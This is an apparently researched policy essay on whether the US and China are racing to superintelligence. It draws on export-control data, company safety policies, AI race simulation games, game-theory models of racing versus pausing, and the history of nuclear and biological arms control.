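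These sales would be difficult to explain if the US government thought it was in a race that would settle the military balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, treats them as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Smugglers also get around the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The data indicate strong Chinese demand for the chips but don't show how buyers use them.

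He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, find that talk of an AI cold war comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter because the same capabilities have civilian and military uses. The military uses are real, however, and military planners would be negligent to ignore them. Military competition would probably continue even if nobody called it a race.

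### National prestige

The evidence for a contest of prestige comes mostly from leaders' statements, and American leaders make more of them. Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the first line of his administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance". China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, although translators disagree about how strong that claim was. More recently, its top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries can have at once. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat artificial general intelligence as a "heroic narrative" and that most Chinese discussion lacks such a narrative.

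Speeches are weak evidence of what a government will do, but they can affect what others do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who co-wrote the hopeful 2020 paper on mistrust, has made the best-known case that the race to superintelligence is largely a story told by interested parties. He calls the idea that China is in such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

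Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives the history. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying about a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned senators that regulation could let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

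A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, and Transformer accepts that some of these people believe what they say. China's conduct is better evidence than their motives. Its government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a serious state programme would need to do. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Rendall and colleagues add that they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China has also received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with about 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

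The best contrary evidence comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That budget is a better guide to what a large Chinese company can afford than the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, a start-up. Transformer compares Zhipu's total with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI as evidence that Chinese companies invest little. State institutions are also involved. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan in investment, and a report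 that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

A shortage of chips might also explain much of China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the shortage is the main reason, China might start racing once it had the chips, and we can infer little from its conduct under the export controls about what it would do without them. Rendall and colleagues also say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public", and a secret programme would be hard to rule out.

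Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore seems right about the Chinese government, as far as outsiders can tell, but only partly right about Chinese companies. The companies with by far the most compute are American, and they are mainly racing one another. An agreement with Beijing would not end that race by itself, but American law could slow it considerably.

It is also unclear how much the winner would gain. According to the Lowy Institute's article, superintelligence is unlikely to give the United States a lasting monopoly, because Chinese developers are close enough to follow, much as other countries built the atomic bomb after the United States did.

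### The three risks of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see three risks if American talk of a race provokes a real one: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They discuss the risk of losing only briefly, noting that at most one country can come first and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

They see several ways a race could lead to war. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let a machine make launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles and aircraft, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before it was too late.

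Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this last possibility. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless, and most leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. Unfortunately, the same complacency would make them careless about loss of control.

The argument about control starts from the claim that an unsafe system is quicker and easier to build than a safe one. A race then rewards developers who skip safety work. It also leaves less time for that work, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to do safety research together. Even if most developers were careful, the least careful one could determine the outcome.

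Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would share human aims. Also, if Chinese developers are only three or four months behind, the United States could not spend much time on safety before they caught up.

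### Whether competition makes developers cut corners

Some AI companies' safety policies allow for competition. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote because, it reasoned, Anthropic would add little to a danger that a rival had already created. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

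These clauses show that companies expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that any company has weakened its safeguards as a result. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would break. But if several companies have such clauses, one careless release could loosen all their policies at once. The weakening of safety commitments that Axios reported in 2026 fits this pattern, although pressure from investors or a changed view of the risks could also explain it.

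The influence on government is easier to see. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which quotes the exchange, calls the outcome a "deregulation sacrifice". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the rivalry has also held back an international safety framework.

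Opponents of regulation clearly find it useful to cite China, but it is much harder to know which rules would exist if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

Competition for customers could do more direct harm by rewarding companies that publish their weights. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 for each of six versions. Neither test shows that competition was to blame. Z.ai might have trained its models the same way without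 rivals, and users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model anyway.

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a real AI race, so some researchers have used games. In Intelligence Rising, small teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams divide their research between capabilities and safety, openly or in secret, as they approach "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team builds it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

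*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 AI race simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the technology companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies close to the goal either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader.

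Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources chose to cheat. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals, and a pause before the most advanced systems often helped.

At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which makes the players' willingness to race more worrying. But the rules encouraged racing, because safety work took resources a team could have used to get ahead. Formal models of racing have a similar limitation, since their results depend on the rewards the modeller assumes.

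The evidence from the games is also rather informal. The three facilitators had helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. This makes the games a poor guide to what Beijing would do, even though players on the Chinese side were often more consistent about reducing risk.

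## When is it rational for rivals to hold back?

A state can rationally hold back from an AI race if it would rather see both sides pause than win a dangerous race alone, and is confident enough that its rival will pause too. If the rivals would rather win alone, each gains by breaking any promise to pause. If they only lack confidence in each other, they want the same outcome and mainly need reassurance.

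### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equal states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause until someone can build it safely. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, which is worth −C to each state. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins 90% of the time, and when both race or both pause, each state has a 50% chance of winning.

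A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.5 to each state. In a mutual race, the states avoid catastrophe 85% of the time, and each then wins half the time. Each state's payoff is 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C, where the 0.15C reflects the 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that races alone faces the same risk but wins 90% of the time if catastrophe is avoided, so it gets 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C. Its paused rival also faces that risk but wins only 10% of the time, so it gets 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C = 0.085 − 0.15C.

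| Outcome for one state | Payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.615 | 0.315 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| It pauses alone | 0.085 − 0.15C | −0.065 | −0.365 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gives a state 0.615 instead of 0.5 if its rival pauses, and 0.275 instead of −0.065 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.275 each, although each would get 0.5 if both paused.

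When C is 3, the two states are in a trust game, also called a stag hunt. A state still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to pause if its rival pauses, because racing alone gives only 0.315. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

Racing alone is worth the same as a mutual pause when 0.765 − 0.15C = 0.5, which gives C = 0.265 / 0.15, or about 1.77. The pause is worth more only if C is higher than this, so catastrophe must be nearly twice as far below losing as winning is above it.

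Even above that point, pausing is better only if the rival is likely enough to pause too. The rival's chance of pausing must be at least 91% with C = 2, 65% with C = 3, and 22% with C = 10. This threshold never reaches zero, because once the rival is racing, the 15% risk exists whether or not the state joins in, and joining improves its odds of winning.

### Which game is the AI race?

Much of the public argument is about which of these games the United States and China are playing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. The article concludes that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational, because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets the prize. In the worked example, this is correct for a state whose rival is already racing but not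 for one whose rival has paused, because racing would then create the risk.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the two countries the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* accepts this kind of analysis for nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI, because it assumes that each side prefers to build superintelligence regardless of what the other does. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape control would not prefer that.

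In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on Just Security in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a trust game, this holds only if each state expects the other to hold back too. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, addresses this condition by arguing that independent auditors could check that companies keep to limits on how they develop and deploy frontier AI. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) explicitly states that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that something constrains the other. Wagman would base that confidence on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so it need not depend on goodwill.

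### How rivals and information affect the risk

States and companies also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

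A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, e. At e = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Each can improve its chance of winning by being slightly less careful, and each expects the others to reason the same way. They settle on a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level.

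Knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. The table shows this risk, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with μ = 2 and enmity = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning.

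Both results have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. If enmity is low and skill matters little, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck does matter. A state that leads by d points wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62% chance of winning when m is 5, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50.

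More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon caution. In the main numerical example, openness is safer than secrecy only when decisiveness (m) is below about 6.

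Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where secrecy did harm. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of the build-up, although one case is not enough to establish how often secrecy has this effect.

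Decisiveness is probably high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when nobody knows what will work. Frontier AI has features of both, because developers improve their models by methods they understand fairly well but do not know whether those methods lead to controllable superintelligence. If decisiveness is high, the small gap between American and Chinese models makes the race more dangerous. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, is more hopeful, concluding that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. Both can be true, because the greater danger would make an agreement more valuable, but a close race would also make each side more tempted to break it.

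### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this kind of model to a moratorium on superintelligence. It has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to a safe win worth 1.
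- Technological uncertainty covers whether anyone can build superintelligence and which state is better able to. The greater it is, the less a lead helps.

Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and remove that risk. The combinations produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in the worked example with C = 3. In Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing reassurance. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

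The model's outcome depends on C when two equal states compete, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). The formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. Keeping uncertainty at 0.1 but reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

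Subversion appears when the gap between rivals is wide. If the frontrunner would win 95% of the time after a mutual pause, then in the low-uncertainty case it pauses at any positive C, while the laggard races unless C is above about 3.9. However, this may require a bitter rivalry. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard is weak.

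Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the worked example, where pausing alone never benefits a state, because the two models differ on who can cause the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues make the risk depend only on the winner's care, so a state that pauses and still wins prevents the catastrophe. The worked example assumes that the full risk arises if any state races. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might carry on and build its own superintelligence. If one uncontrolled system anywhere is enough for disaster, the worked example is closer to the truth, and a state cannot protect itself by being careful while its rival races. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take less care because each benefits less from its own caution.

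The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such surveys do not measure how much of the danger a pause would remove. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control has risen since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Beijing. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

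### When pacing pays

Most of the models so far let each side choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. They ask when profit alone would lead the companies to choose pacing, which means slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

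Each company's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the distance above the threshold grows.

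A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies gain α − β in profit for each unit they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose that the companies start level with each other and with the threshold, each earning a profit of 1. If they pace forever, both advance at speed g and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). The discounted value of those profits is:

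1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race forever, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the changing danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much. The value of racing is then:

1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

Pacing is worth at least as much when the first denominator is no larger than the second:

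r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + effective hazard

Cancelling r and rearranging gives the condition:

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, which is the extra speed, 1 − g, times the growth from each unit of shared progress. Racing together pays better only if this extra growth exceeds the danger. Faster safety research raises g, so the companies give up less by staying at the threshold, and the condition for holding back is easier to meet.

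Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing requires a hazard of at least 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the hazard here is well above that. Pacing is worth 1 / 2.5 = 0.40 to each company, compared with 1 / 2.9 = 0.34 for racing.

That does not guarantee that they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each company responds only to current capabilities and the current threshold, and find three regions:

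| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing everywhere is not |

The upper boundary contains α instead of α − β because a company that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's. In the numerical example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 is in the middle region. There, a company with a small lead does slightly worse if it slows down while its rival keeps racing (0.3396 instead of 0.3448). The middle region therefore resembles the trust game.

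Pacing must also start early enough. If the companies are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety research to catch up means giving up so much growth and facing so much danger that they keep racing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, L, when the rival deploys its model. A company that secretly races while the other paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Whatever the delay, pacing fails in the lowest region and survives in the highest. In the middle region, if the hazard always stays below the upper boundary, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough.

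The longest acceptable delay depends on the danger. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of the model's time. If the hazard is 0.6, pacing is barely worthwhile and the maximum is only about 0.09, so a short period of secrecy is enough to undermine pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about unreleased models, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Openness can be harmful in *Racing to the Precipice* because teams in that model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close simply tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams can respond to each other, so they can also threaten to race if the other side does. Openness is therefore more useful when there is an agreement to enforce.

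A weakness of the model is its assumption that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. Supporters of racing say researchers need the most advanced AI systems to learn how to control them, in which case slowing down would also slow safety work. Racing could equally draw money and people away from safety. Either effect would change the condition for pacing.

### Where the assumptions may fail

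Most of these models treat a state as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government facing re-election might prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two races at once, one between the superpowers and another between about five companies, perhaps as few as two or as many as a dozen. A government could keep a promise to pause only if it could make its companies comply. Having several companies on each side also adds competitors, and in the *Racing to the Precipice* model, more competitors usually mean more danger.

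A ruler's interests can also differ from the country's. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give its controllers extraordinary power at home, which is probably incompatible with democratic checks. They consider this a reason for the state not to race, but an ambitious leader might race to gain that power.

The worked example also assumes that both states agree about the danger. Suppose that C is 3 and one state puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%. The second state expects 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.705 from racing alone, which is more than the 0.5 from a mutual pause, so it races whatever its rival does. The first state, if it knows this, races too. With these payoffs, a mutual pause is stable only if both states put the risk above about 10%. Shared evidence about the risk might solve this problem, but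 more trust would not.

The two countries are also not equal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A joint pause looks fair when each side has an even chance of winning afterwards, but a country that would probably lose has much less reason to agree, as the laggard's behaviour in Subversion suggests.

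The assumption that the winner gets a decisive prize may matter most. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that racing brings several separate dangers, including war and misuse, which would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend. They also say much safety research is of little use unless developers can stop when a test goes badly, and racing makes stopping harder.

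For these reasons they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. But the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing while a rival pauses is still worth 4 and so remains tempting.

Countries have less reason to race if winning is unlikely to let them dominate their rivals. An AI system might allow its owner to dominate countries with much weaker systems, but not a competitor that is only slightly behind. A large lead would be hard to build, since competitors can steal or distil a model. A country that feared domination might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

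If losing in the worked example is worth 0.3 instead of 0, because the loser keeps its independence and some of the benefits, then a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and racing alone is worth about 0.79 − 0.15C. When C = 1, racing alone is worth about 0.64, slightly less than a mutual pause, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the premise that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that China would then rationally see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, especially if the system might disable China's nuclear deterrent. The larger the advantage, the more reason a rival has to attack before anyone gains it. Katzke and Futerman therefore regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which informed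 and rational states race only if they believe that others will.

Together, these arguments weaken the case for racing, because a country can tolerate losing if the prize is not decisive, and trying to win a decisive prize may start a war. A supporter of racing could reply that the rival might not notice in time or might not dare to attack, and that even a small chance of being permanently dominated is intolerable. This reply has some merit, since neither side can be sure how the other would react. But it is a much better reason to race in secret against a rival that is already racing than to start a race.

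### Five ways to change the game

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five factors that make competing AI companies more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to a different part of the worked example.

| Factor | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Belief that the rival will pause | If C = 3, pausing pays once the rival is 65% likely to pause. If C = 1, no amount of trust is enough |
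| Shared upside | Value of a mutual pause | If C = 1, raising it from 0.5 to above 0.615 creates a trust game |
| Low exposure | Value of pausing alone | If C = 3, adding 0.1 lowers the trust needed from 65% to 56% |
| Low advantage | Value of racing alone | If C = 1, a penalty of more than 0.115 creates a trust game |
| Shared downside | Value of a mutual race | If C = 3, subtracting 0.1 lowers the trust needed from 65% to 56% |

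Only shared upside and low advantage can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, because only they make pausing together better than racing alone. If C is 1, a large enough change in exposure or shared downside turns the dilemma into a game of chicken, in which each state wants to race while the other gives way.

If both governments believe them, warnings about catastrophe can change the game, but only because they lower the value of racing alone as well as the value of a mutual race. In the example, the warnings raise C, which lowers both values by the same amount.

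A state can make restraint benefit both sides by offering its rival something valuable. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing if both sides keep gaining from it. It would also suit a country that is unwilling to stay in second place without getting something for it.

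Early detection lowers the payoff from racing alone and raises the payoff from pausing alone. For example, if inspectors find a secret project soon enough to cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 90% to 70%, the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable falls from 1.77 to about 0.63. With C = 3, the trust needed falls from 65% to 32%.

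## Have rival states restrained dangerous technology before?

Rival states have restrained dangerous technologies several times, but usually after both sides already had them. They have done best with things that are hard to hide, such as missile silos, or cheap to replace, such as the gases that damaged the ozone layer. They failed in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy before any other country had built a bomb.

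### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and control the plants that could make bomb material. The drafters had little faith in inspection or policing, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to guess what the ore was for.

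President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it stricter. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons first and discuss how to verify the ban afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, and neither changed its position in six months of debate. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December.

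A plan with less demanding terms would probably have failed too. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb with the help of espionage, and one of its diplomats privately told Baruch's aide that Moscow wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies", according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. But the American terms also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will object to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Salib uses the same reasoning to predict that China would reject permanent second place.

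The plan also had a hidden technical weakness. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that experts in 1946 thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s it had turned out to be too plentiful for anyone to control every mine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, therefore has a more modest job, mainly regulation and oversight. It grew out of Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. Some of them, including India, built weapons anyway. This is an awkward precedent for spreading AI widely while trying to control its dangerous uses.

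### Nuclear treaties after 1946

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both were spending heavily on weapons that did not make them safer. That gave them a reason to agree on limits, but each still had to be able to check that the other was complying. Talks on freezing strategic missiles failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to satellites, which could by then count missiles in fixed silos without the other side's help.

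The INF Treaty of 1987 went further and eliminated all land-based intermediate-range missiles. These were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily miss them. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The negotiators settled on close inspection of a single missile plant. A sensor there showed whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type, without revealing the design of any other missile. Soviet leaders had resisted inspections for decades, but came to suspect that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

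Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that such treaties kept the arms race from getting worse. That is plausible but hard to prove, and the race still produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons. Most of the treaties have since collapsed. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, in 2020 (HCSS, a Dutch think tank, 2024). In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons.

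New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has long refused formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, reported that the three leaders declared in November that nuclear war "must never be fought" but made no commitment to cut or cap their arsenals.

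The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has lasted better, partly because it requires less of the strongest countries. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian technology. Only four more countries have nuclear weapons today: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. According to one work in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China jointly keeping dangerous AI from others than for the two countries restraining themselves.

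### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Governments gave these weapons up fairly easily because they seemed unreliable on the battlefield and the strongest powers had nuclear weapons anyway. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969.

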